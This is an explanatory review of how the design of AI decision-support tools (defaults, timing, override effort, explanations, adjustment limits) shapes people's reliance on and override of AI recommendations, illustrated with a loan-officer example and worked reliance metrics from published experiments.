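# How the Design of Decision Tools Affects Reliance on and Override of AI Recommendations

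## What choice architecture means for AI advice

Many organisations use software that recommends a decision but leave the decision itself to a person. A bank's model recommends that a loan officer refuse an application, or an image-reading system advises a radiologist to call a patient back for a second scan. The person is usually allowed to reject the advice. Whether people reject it in the right cases depends on how good the advice is and how well they know their work. It also depends on when the tool shows the advice, what happens if nobody acts, and how much effort it takes to reject the advice. These features are part of the tool's choice architecture, which is the way a designer arranges and presents options to a decision-maker, including defaults, order, timing and the effort each option takes.

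The term "choice architecture" comes from behavioural economics. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2014) call anyone who creates the environment in which others decide a "choice architect", and they list defaults, feedback, incentives and allowance for error among the architect's tools. They wrote about public policy and wanted to help people make choices that were better by those people's own standards, without forcing an outcome on anyone. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that the architects of AI tools are the developers who build the model and the designers who build the screen around it. These developers and designers can steer a decision without removing any option. They can't avoid the role, because the advice has to appear at some moment and something has to happen to a file that nobody opens.

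### One loan application

A bakery applies to a bank for a loan to buy a second oven. The file contains two years of accounts, a credit record and a letter from a supermarket that wants to stock the bakery's bread. The bank's model, which uses only the accounts and the credit record, recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the file and the recommendation. She can accept the recommendation and refuse the loan, or override it, which means making a final decision that differs from it. The bank will eventually learn whether the bakery repays, but only if she approves the loan.

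Two branches could use the same model but set up the decision tool differently. In the first, the word "refuse" appears as soon as the officer opens the file, the system sends the refusal letter at six o'clock unless someone stops it, and an officer who wants to lend must write half a page for the regional manager. In the second, the officer records her own decision before she sees the model's recommendation, which comes with an estimated chance of repayment, and she can approve or refuse the loan with one click. Although the model gives both branches the same advice about the bakery, there is little reason to expect them to make the same loans.

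### What the designer can change

The two branches differ in several ways at once. A designer can make five choices without changing the model: whether the person may refuse or change the advice, when it appears, what the default is, how hard it is to override, and what the advice contains.

Decision tools differ in how much freedom they give people to refuse a recommendation. A bank can require the officer to follow it, let her ignore it, or let her change it within limits, for instance by moving a credit score up or down a few points. Researchers have tested this kind of limited adjustment in forecasting experiments. Other designs let her hand a case over to the model entirely. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, includes studies in which people delegated a decision without seeing the model's answer and could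 not supervise it afterwards. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), writing about educational software in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, treat the issue as a question of who has the authority to start, veto or override an action.

AI advice can appear together with the case, which researchers call concurrent advice or an AI-first workflow. It can appear only after the person has recorded a judgment, in a judge-first order (called "human-first" in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024)). Or it can stay hidden until the person asks for it, as on-demand advice. The last two are examples of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think before they accept advice. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* reviewed 105 articles and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. About half of them (67) followed the AI-first pattern. In 28 the person answered first,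 and in 25 the person had to request an answer or supporting information.

A default is what happens if the person takes no action. The six o'clock letter is a straightforward example. Tutoring software has defaults too. Borchers and colleagues compare a program that shows a hint automatically after repeated errors with one that waits for the pupil to ask. Pupils can get the hint in both programs, but in the first, the software largely controls when they get help.

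Overriding a recommendation takes time and sometimes requires a written reason or a second signature. It can also make the person uneasy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the examples of a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk score and a doctor who fears the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure. In their account, a recommendation may change what the decision-maker believes about the case, or it may alter her preferences by making departure unpleasant, so that it works as a default even where the software has none. The loan officer faces this second effect. If she overrides the model and the bakery fails, the file shows that she went against the system, whereas nobody is likely to notice if she follows the model and the bank loses a good customer.

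Lastly, the designer chooses what the tool shows. It can show a bare "refuse", a probability, a recommendation with reasons, or information that stops short of a recommendation, as when a system shows clinicians that a patient's risk of gestational diabetes is high and leaves the next step to them. Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", tools that set out evidence for and against the options without recommending any of them. The tool can also show nothing. In the hiring example of *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), the designer decides whether the software recommends hiring an applicant, recommends rejection or sends nothing. The option to send nothing matters there because some employers might decide one way without a recommendation and the opposite way after receiving either recommendation.

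These choices affect one another. For example, a one-click override is of little use to an officer who opens the file after the letter has gone out.

### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

Judging whether one screen is better than another requires a definition of a good response to advice. Suppose the bank could know whether the bakery would repay. The model's advice to refuse the loan would then be either right or wrong, and the officer would either follow it or reject it.

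| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right: the bakery would not repay | Appropriate reliance. The bank avoids a loss. | Under-reliance. The bank lends and loses money. |
| The advice is wrong: the bakery would repay | Over-reliance. The bank turns away a good customer. | Appropriate reliance. The bank lends and gets its money back. |

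Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct recommendation when one's own judgment is wrong. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects correct advice decides wrongly, so the condition about one's own judgment is always met. With more options, these categories are less clear because a person can reject wrong advice and still decide wrongly. For example, a loan officer who rejects a badly chosen interest rate might set another bad one.

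All of these terms describe behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, a behaviour, from trust, an attitude. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is their best option.

Researchers do not all fill in the table the same way. If the officer had already decided to refuse the bakery before she saw the model's mistaken "refuse", her decision would still be over-reliance under the broad definition, because she followed wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the advice only confirmed an existing mistake. They count over-reliance when the person was right at first and the advice led her to the wrong answer, as when a physician who would have found a cancer unaided misses it when using the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed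 22 experimental studies and found that ten used the broad approach and ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues. The narrower count and its formulas require a record of what the person thought before the advice appeared, which an AI-first tool does not produce.

The table also shows why designers struggle to reduce both errors at once. A change that only makes officers follow the model more often moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the bank makes fewer bad loans but turns away more good customers. To do better in both rows, the officer must be able to tell right advice from wrong, which requires something in the case that reveals the mistake. The supermarket's letter might do so, since the model did not use it. Schemmer and colleagues observe that when a model's errors are random and leave no such trace, the best policy for performance is to follow the model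 every time if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never if it is less accurate.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists have described two opposite tendencies in how people treat automated advice. The first, automation bias, is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. The idea grew out of research in the 1990s on how pilots worked with automated cockpit aids. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two sorts of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice despite evidence against it, as when the officer refuses the bakery even though she has the supermarket's letter in front of her. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, if the bank's software normally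 flags forged accounts and raises no flag this time, the officer may not check the accounts.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. The idea came from forecasting experiments in the 2010s, in which people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, though the model was more accurate than the human forecasters. An officer would show algorithm aversion if they remembered the one florist the model wrongly turned down and discounted its advice on every shop after that.

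People both under-rely and over-rely on AI advice, and the same group can do both on the same task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, found that the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not show that under-reliance was twice as serious as over-reliance. Green describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. A general campaign to increase or decrease trust in the tool would therefore address only one of the two errors.

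A single outcome is not enough to infer automation bias or algorithm aversion. Raees and Papangelis list automation bias among the possible causes of over-reliance and algorithm aversion among the possible causes of under-reliance, but both outcomes can have other causes. For example, an officer may weigh everything in the file carefully and still follow wrong advice because nothing in it contradicted the advice.

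### Why a right to override does not show judgment

Governments rely heavily on a human reviewer at the end of the process. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for human input that is "meaningful". A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to get around because, on a literal reading, it doesn't apply if an employee simply clicks "accept" on every file. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has tried to close this gap. Under its guidance, a decision is not exempt from the relevant article of European data protection law just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

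A rubber stamp and a considered agreement look the same in the decision log. One officer reads the supermarket's letter, decides that the contract is too uncertain to lend against, and accepts the model's advice. Another accepts it between two phone calls. Override rates don't show how carefully officers considered the advice either. A low rate may mean that officers are inattentive or that the model is seldom wrong, and an officer who lends to everyone she has met in person will override often without giving the advice much thought. American judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice, and on Green's reading of the evidence, they typically do so in detrimental ways.

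A design can also discourage people from using a right they formally have. The officer in the branch with the six o'clock letter may lend to the bakery, but only if she gets to the file in time and is prepared to write to the regional manager. Borchers and colleagues argue that giving learners a choice does not by itself establish agency, because people also follow recommendations to save effort, and an observer can mistake this for a decision of their own.

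Green finds three components in policies that call for meaningful oversight: the human reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. A right to override supplies only the authority. Green also argues that granting this authority does not improve outcomes, since officials in most high-stakes settings already have it and tend to use it badly. That may be too strong as a general rule, because Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. And without the right to override, the loan officer could not act on the supermarket's letter even if she had read it closely. Her decisions across many files would give better evidence of her judgment, by showing whether she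 overrides the model more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

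## How a design is evaluated

To find out whether a loan officer overrides the model in the right cases, a researcher must know what the model advised, what the officer decided, and which decision was right. It also helps to know what the officer would have decided without the model. Many evaluations lack this information, which makes it hard to tell an officer who followed the advice from one who would have made the same decision anyway.

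### Agreement and switching

In the simplest procedure, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once. The researcher then measures how often the decision matches the advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the agreement percentage. A bank could compute it from its ordinary logs.

Agreement with a model doesn't show reliance on it, because people and models often reach the same answer independently. Suppose an officer makes yes-or-no decisions on 100 files without looking at the model's advice. She is right in 80 files, the model is also right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would both be right in 64 files and both wrong in 4, so they would agree in 68.

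Even when researchers analyze right and wrong advice separately, they can mistake agreement for reliance. The model was wrong in 20 files, and the officer, who never saw its advice, made the same mistake in 4 of them. A researcher who counts every match with wrong advice as over-reliance would report a rate of 20% for this officer. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether wrong advice changed a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

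In a two-stage procedure, participants give a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers can then compute the switch percentage, which is how often participants change their first answer to match the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-stage procedure and four showed the advice with the case, so some did both. Researchers can't measure reliance in cases where the first answer already matches the advice, so von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) exclude these cases in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

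The two-stage procedure turns any tool into a judge-first one, because people must answer before they see the advice. A bank that wanted to test an AI-first screen would have to change the screen to do so. It could instead show the advice to a random subset of its officers and compare their accuracy with that of the rest. This would measure the average effect of the advice but not identify which decisions it changed.

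Some people also have no first answer to record. Zheng and colleagues studied 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT during quizzes, and they point out that a student may consult the chatbot before forming a view. They instead coded whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This method doesn't require a first answer, but it can't distinguish a student who needed the help from one who already knew the material. It also can't show whether the student learned anything, which would require testing the student without help.

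People's ratings of how much they rely on a tool are a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Two rates for two kinds of error

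With a first answer on record, a researcher can measure the two errors separately. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the advice matches the first answer. They summarise the other four with two rates:

*Relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

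*Relative self-reliance* = right first answers that people kept after wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose that in 20 files the officer was wrong at first and the model was right. She switched to the model's answer in 8 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 40%. In another 10 files, she was right at first and the model was wrong. She kept her answer in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. These results are often easier to understand as switching rates. She switched in 40% of the files where switching would help and in 30% of the files where it would hurt, gaining eight right decisions and losing three.

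Both rates would be 100% for someone who always knew when to switch. An officer who accepts every recommendation has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero, and an officer who ignores the model has the reverse. If a design raises one rate without lowering the other, it has improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues used these rates to test explanations. About 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the highlights had not simply made people follow more advice. That is plausible, but with about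 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in switches from right answers to wrong ones.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples corrected more of their wrong first answers than people who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they kept fewer of their right first answers than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise. The second effect, a fall in relative self-reliance, could have been anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points.

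A single combined score can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise such a score.

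### Weight of advice

Many decisions are numbers, such as a credit limit or a probability of repayment, and people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

*Weight of advice* = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts the bakery's chance of repayment at 60%, the model estimates 40%, and she settles on 55%, she has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is unstable when the two are close, because a small adjustment then produces a large ratio.

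An average weight can also mislead, because a group average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group adopted it and the other half ignored it. The weight measures only how much the advice influenced people. To find out whether the influence helped, a researcher still has to compare the first and final estimates with the true value.

### When a design increases both kinds of switching

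*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI more readily when it seems to understand them. The participants were 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. In each of six trials, they chose which of two countries had the larger population, read a message from the AI, and gave a final answer. The AI always recommended the country the participant had not chosen, so its advice was correct only when the participant's first answer was wrong.

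Half the participants received a neutral message that recorded their choice and gave the recommendation. The other half received a warmer message that acknowledged their perspective and called their first judgment understandable before giving the same recommendation. The warmer message added no evidence about the two countries, but it raised harmful switching from 24.2% to 32.3% and beneficial switching from 26.3% to 39.4%.

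Beneficial switching rose by 13.1 percentage points and harmful switching by only 8.1, so the warm message might look like an improvement. Whether it is one depends on how often each kind of case occurs. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the first answer is right. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, is:

(1 − *p*) × 13.1 − *p* × 8.1

The warm message leaves accuracy unchanged when *p* = 13.1 ÷ (13.1 + 8.1), or about 62%. It raises accuracy if people are right in fewer than 62% of disagreements and lowers it if they are right in more. In the experiment, people were right at first in 1,777 of 2,772 trials, or 64%. At that share, the warm message lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point.

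The next table applies the same switching rates to other values of *p* and adds two simple policies for comparison. It assumes that people would switch at the same rates in each situation.

| First answer right, as a share of disagreements | Accuracy with no advice | With the neutral message | With the warm message | If people always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 46.1% | 50.7% | 60% |
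| 58% | 58% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 42% |
| 64% | 64% | 58.0% | 57.5% | 36% |

In the middle row, people do better with the warm message than with the neutral one, but they would do better still with no advice. An experiment that compared only the two messages would not show this. In the top row, the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, and the warm message helps a good deal, but only because it moves people closer to always following the AI.

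Mizrak and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the warm message affected one kind of switching more than the other. They add that their design could not show whether warmth changes people's sensitivity to the AI's accuracy, because each participant's first answer determined whether the advice was right. The warm message was also longer and differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference had the effect.

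### The person alone, the AI alone and the best use of both

Comparing assisted people with unaided people shows whether the AI helped them. To find out whether the people added anything to the AI, a researcher must also measure the AI alone. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, assisted people achieve appropriate reliance only if they outperform both unaided people and the AI alone.

That bar doesn't show how much better people could have done, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds an upper limit. This is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.

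For example, an officer's first decision might differ from the model's recommendation in 100 loan files. In 80 of them, nothing in the file shows when the model is wrong, and the model is right in 70 of these. The other 20 files contain a letter like the supermarket's, which the model did not use, and the model is right in only 5 of these.

| How the officer decides | Right decisions out of 100 |
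|---|---|
| She always keeps her own first decision | 25 |
| She always follows the model | 75 |
| She follows the model unless there is a letter | 85 |
| She follows the model in 80 files but ignores the letters when choosing which | 65 |
| She keeps her own decision whenever there is a letter, and in half of the other files | 55 |

The baseline is 75, the better of the two simple policies, and the best achievable score is 85. Combining the officer and the model can therefore raise the score by at most 10 above the baseline.

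The officer who ignores the letters follows the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but she loses 20 right decisions because she follows it in the wrong files. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. The officer in the last row acts on every letter, but she follows the model in only 40 files when she should follow it in 80. She loses 30 right decisions, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The first officer needs help noticing the letters, and the second needs help learning how accurate the model is when there is no letter.

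Most people lose something in both ways. To separate the losses, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that anyone could reach while following the AI as often as the person did. With *R* for the best achievable score, *R*ₘ for the best score at the person's own rate of following, *B* for the person's actual score and Δ for the gap between the baseline and *R*:

*Reliance loss* = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ Δ

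*Discrimination loss* = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ Δ

Dividing by Δ puts each loss in proportion to what the person could have gained from combining the two sources.

This method also avoids blaming people for mistakes nobody could have spotted. Under the common definition of appropriate reliance, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also gives, even the ideal officer over-relies in 10 of the 80 files without a letter, because she follows the model when it is wrong. Yet she cannot tell which 10 these are, and overriding more of the 80 files would lower her score. Guo and colleagues instead define "over-reliance" as following the model more often than the ideal decision-maker does.

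Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. The best achievable score was barely above the AI's own, so the experiment was unlikely to show a joint gain under any design. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The assisted people outperformed both the unaided people and the AI alone. Explanations brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust the AI less would not have addressed.

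The upper limit is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. If researchers treat the observed outcomes as fully predictable, they give the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. If they group similar cases, they discard details that a careful person could use. Guo and colleagues calculate the limit both ways to get a range, and they report that their conclusions held under both.

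### What pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large synthesis to use the stricter comparison. This meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

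The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This explanation is consistent with their data, but they did not test it.

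Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a second synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

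The second figure rests on only 171 results, fewer than one in ten, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone and so cannot show whether the person improved on it. For the 2026 synthesis, AI agents searched for studies, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics. The two syntheses still agree on the main result, although they used different methods and largely different experiments.

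Neither average shows whether a particular tool works, because results varied greatly between experiments. The syntheses also differ in their findings on design features. In the 2024 synthesis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 synthesis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as something to test in future experiments. Where the law requires a human decision, the goal may not be to outperform the AI, and the comparison with unaided people matters more.

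### Staged errors and stand-in participants

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant has to see 160 recommendations, on average, to get eight wrong ones. Researchers who study wrong advice often save time by making it more common. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected each participant's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight.

This choice can change whether a tool appears to help or harm. Participants who saw no explanations were right in 55.5% of their first answers and 53.9% of their final ones, so the advice seems to have done slight harm. If the AI had been right on 86% of the reviews, its errors had been unrelated to the participants' errors, and they had switched answers at the same rates, they would have corrected wrong answers on about 11% of the reviews and abandoned right answers on about 2%. Their final accuracy would then have been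 close to 65%.

The comparison with the AI would also have changed. On the selected reviews, the AI alone was right half the time, and the assisted participants did slightly better. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, they would have trailed it by more than 20 points.

Reporting the two switching rates separately lets readers redo this arithmetic for a tool with a different accuracy. But the rates may also change with the tool's accuracy, because people may stop checking for errors if they seldom find any, or ignore the tool's advice if they notice errors constantly. In the study by Mizrak and colleagues, participants never saw the AI agree with them, which would not happen with an ordinary tool. Seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, which gives researchers full control over its errors, but a real system might make different kinds of mistakes.

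The participants are often stand-ins for professionals too. Twenty of the 22 studies in that review used novices. Schemmer and colleagues recruited theirs from an online platform and paid them a 12-cent bonus for each right answer. A loan officer knows her customers and may recognise the supermarket's name on the letter, so she has more to add to the model than a novice. She also has a manager and a career to think about, which may make her less willing to override it. Experiments with novices may therefore understate what professionals can contribute and overstate how freely they will act on what they know.

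The syntheses don't settle whether the type of participant matters. It made no significant difference in the 2024 synthesis, whereas in the 2026 one crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. The crowdworkers may simply have received different tasks. Recruiting people with jobs isn't enough either. Mizrak and colleagues' participants were all employed, but presumably few of them compared national populations for a living. A better test would give professionals and novices the same cases, taken from the professionals' own work.

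### Outcomes that nobody sees

In most laboratory tasks, the researcher knows the right answer to every case. In real decisions, such as the bakery's loan, the decision itself often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome of a case.

Suppose a judge makes bail decisions for 100 defendants, and an algorithm advises on each. The judge releases 70, and 14 of them miss their court date.

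| | The judge released the defendant | The judge jailed the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm advised release | 60 defendants: 10 missed court | 10 defendants: outcome unknown |
| The algorithm advised jail | 10 defendants: 4 missed court | 20 defendants: outcome unknown |

If the court had followed the algorithm every time, it would also have released 70 people: the 60 in the top left cell and the 10 in the top right. Ten of the 60 missed court. Nobody knows how many of the other 10 would have, because they were in jail. Between 10 and 20 people would therefore have missed court under the algorithm, compared with 14 under the judge. The algorithm does better than the judge if fewer than four of the jailed defendants would have missed court, and worse if more than four.

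The judge may have had a reason to treat the ten differently from the 60. Perhaps several of the ten told the court that they planned to leave the state, which the algorithm's data did not include. Filling the gap by assuming that the ten would have behaved like the 60 leaves out this kind of knowledge, which might justify an override. Under that assumption, one in six of the ten would have missed court, and the algorithm would do better than the judge, with about 12 missed court dates in total.

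The same gap distorts any assessment of the judge's overrides. The judge departed from the advice 20 times, releasing ten defendants and jailing ten. Six of the released defendants appeared in court and four did not, but the court does not know whether the jailed defendants would have appeared. It can therefore see mistakes only among the lenient overrides.

Experiments based on old court files have the same problem, because they can include only defendants whom a judge released if the researcher needs to know who missed court. Researchers can narrow the range of possible answers when cases are assigned to judges at random, because lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would have jailed. A bank could approve a small random share of the loans it would normally refuse to see whether they are repaid, though it would have to accept the losses.

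Without such measures, a bank that judged its override policy only by recorded losses would count the money lost on loans that staff approved against the model's recommendation, but not the profit missed when staff followed the model and refused applicants who would have repaid.

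## Letting users decline or change the advice

A bank that can't tell whether its officers' overrides help may be tempted to forbid or limit them. Doing so could make decisions better or worse, depending on what information the officers have that the model lacks, and could also affect whether they are willing to use the model. Researchers have mostly studied these questions with numerical forecasts, because people can change them by a little or a lot.

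Suppose the bank's model forecasts each applicant's sales for the coming year and puts the bakery's at $200,000. If the output is binding, the loan officer must use that figure. In an all-or-nothing choice, she decides in advance whether to use the model's forecasts or her own for all her files. Limited adjustment lets her move the model's figure by up to, say, $5,000. With free adjustment, she sees the model's figure and can enter any number. Binding output is a useful comparison because it shows how accurate the forecasts would be if nobody changed them, though it is not really advice.

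### Three experiments with test scores

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast American high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and home region. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

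In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory each forecast the scores of 20 students. Most first had to choose whether to use a model's forecasts or only their own. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A separate group was not given this choice but saw all the model's forecasts and could adjust them freely.

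People offered the fixed forecasts made larger errors than every other group, mainly because so few of them used the model. Those who declined it never saw its forecasts, so they could not learn from them. People who could adjust the forecasts freely did see them, and stayed within about 8 percentiles of them on average. No one in this group had an average error above 28 percentiles.

The second experiment tested how much freedom people needed. The 816 participants, recruited online, did the same task. When the model's forecasts were fixed, 47% of participants chose to use it. That share rose to 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and was 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. Each of the three groups with adjustable forecasts was more accurate than the group with fixed ones.

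In both of these experiments, people committed to a method before they had used the model or seen it make a mistake. The third experiment, with 818 online participants, had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely, and nobody could opt out. People then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model's forecasts unchanged, use only their own, or adjust the model's. Some were offered limited adjustment and the others free adjustment.

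More than 80% of each group chose to keep using the model in some form, though they now knew it was imperfect. The average errors in the second round were:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model with limited adjustment | 17.9 |
| The model unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model with free adjustment | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Participants chose their own methods, so some of these differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each method. But participants were randomly assigned to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors. The limit kept their forecasts closer to the model's but did not make them measurably more accurate than the model alone.

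### The same choice in other tasks

In another experiment, reported in an earlier working paper, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 1,040 people to rank American states by number of departing airline passengers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. In both tasks, many more people chose the model when they could change its forecasts.

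| Task | Chose the model when its forecasts were fixed | Chose the model when they could change its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% (each by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of the 20) |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (each by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) |
| Airline passengers | 47% | 75% (each by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20) |
| Bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% (each by up to 50 bicycles) |

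Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their participants charts of how the model worked. The charts had no measurable effect on how many participants chose the model or on the size of their errors.

### Why people accepted tight limits

The model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, so people who could change a forecast by only two percentiles could correct little of the error. If people mainly wanted to fix the model's mistakes, a looser limit should have attracted more of them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but do not much care how much. Consistent with this, people who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and people who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3.

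People seem to dislike committing to forecasts they can't change, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's from 21% to 41%.

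After the first round of the third experiment, people who could adjust by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust freely, and about half of each group chose the same method again. The researchers did not test whether people would stay content with a limit of two percentiles. A loan officer who repeatedly hits a tight limit when she has good reasons for a larger change might come to see her control as a formality.

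### More use without better judgment

An adjustable model can make forecasts more accurate simply because more people use it. To estimate this effect roughly, suppose that each method has the average error shown in the second-round table, whichever group people belong to. If 32% use the fixed model and the rest forecast on their own, the average error is 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited adjustment and the rest forecast on their own, it falls to 19.5. Nearly all of that improvement comes from people giving up their own forecasts, since limited adjustment and the unchanged model are almost equally accurate. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the error would be 18.2.

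In the airline experiment, letting people change any 10 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but the group's errors were about as large as those of the group with fixed forecasts. Some people who used the model made large changes that cancelled out its benefit. Those who declined the adjustable model also forecast worse than those who declined the fixed one, perhaps because they were less careful.

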